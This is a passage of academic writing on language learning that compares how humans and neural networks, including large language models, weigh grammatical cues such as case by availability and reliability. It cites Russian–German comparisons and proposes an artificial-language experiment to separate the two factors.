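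None of these studies gave people and networks the same task while varying availability and reliability independently, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Yang and colleagues mention that in 2025 Ma and Xu repeated a 1988 artificial-language experiment with large language models and found that the frequency of marker words had only a limited effect. People in the original experiment had learned more easily when those words were frequent. This comparison comes close, but it didn't vary reliability.

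Russian and German provide another partial comparison. Both use word order, animacy, case and agreement to show who is acting, but case is available more often in Russian. Kempe and MacWhinney, in *Processing of morphological and semantic cues in Russian and German*, used this difference to study how availability and reliability affect people's interpretation of sentences. Adults learning Russian begin to use case much earlier than adults learning German, and a connectionist model has reproduced this result. But the two languages differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of availability. An artificial language could do so by combining high and low availability with high and low reliability. People and networks could then receive the same sentences once each, in the same order, and be tested along the way on sentences whose cues conflict.
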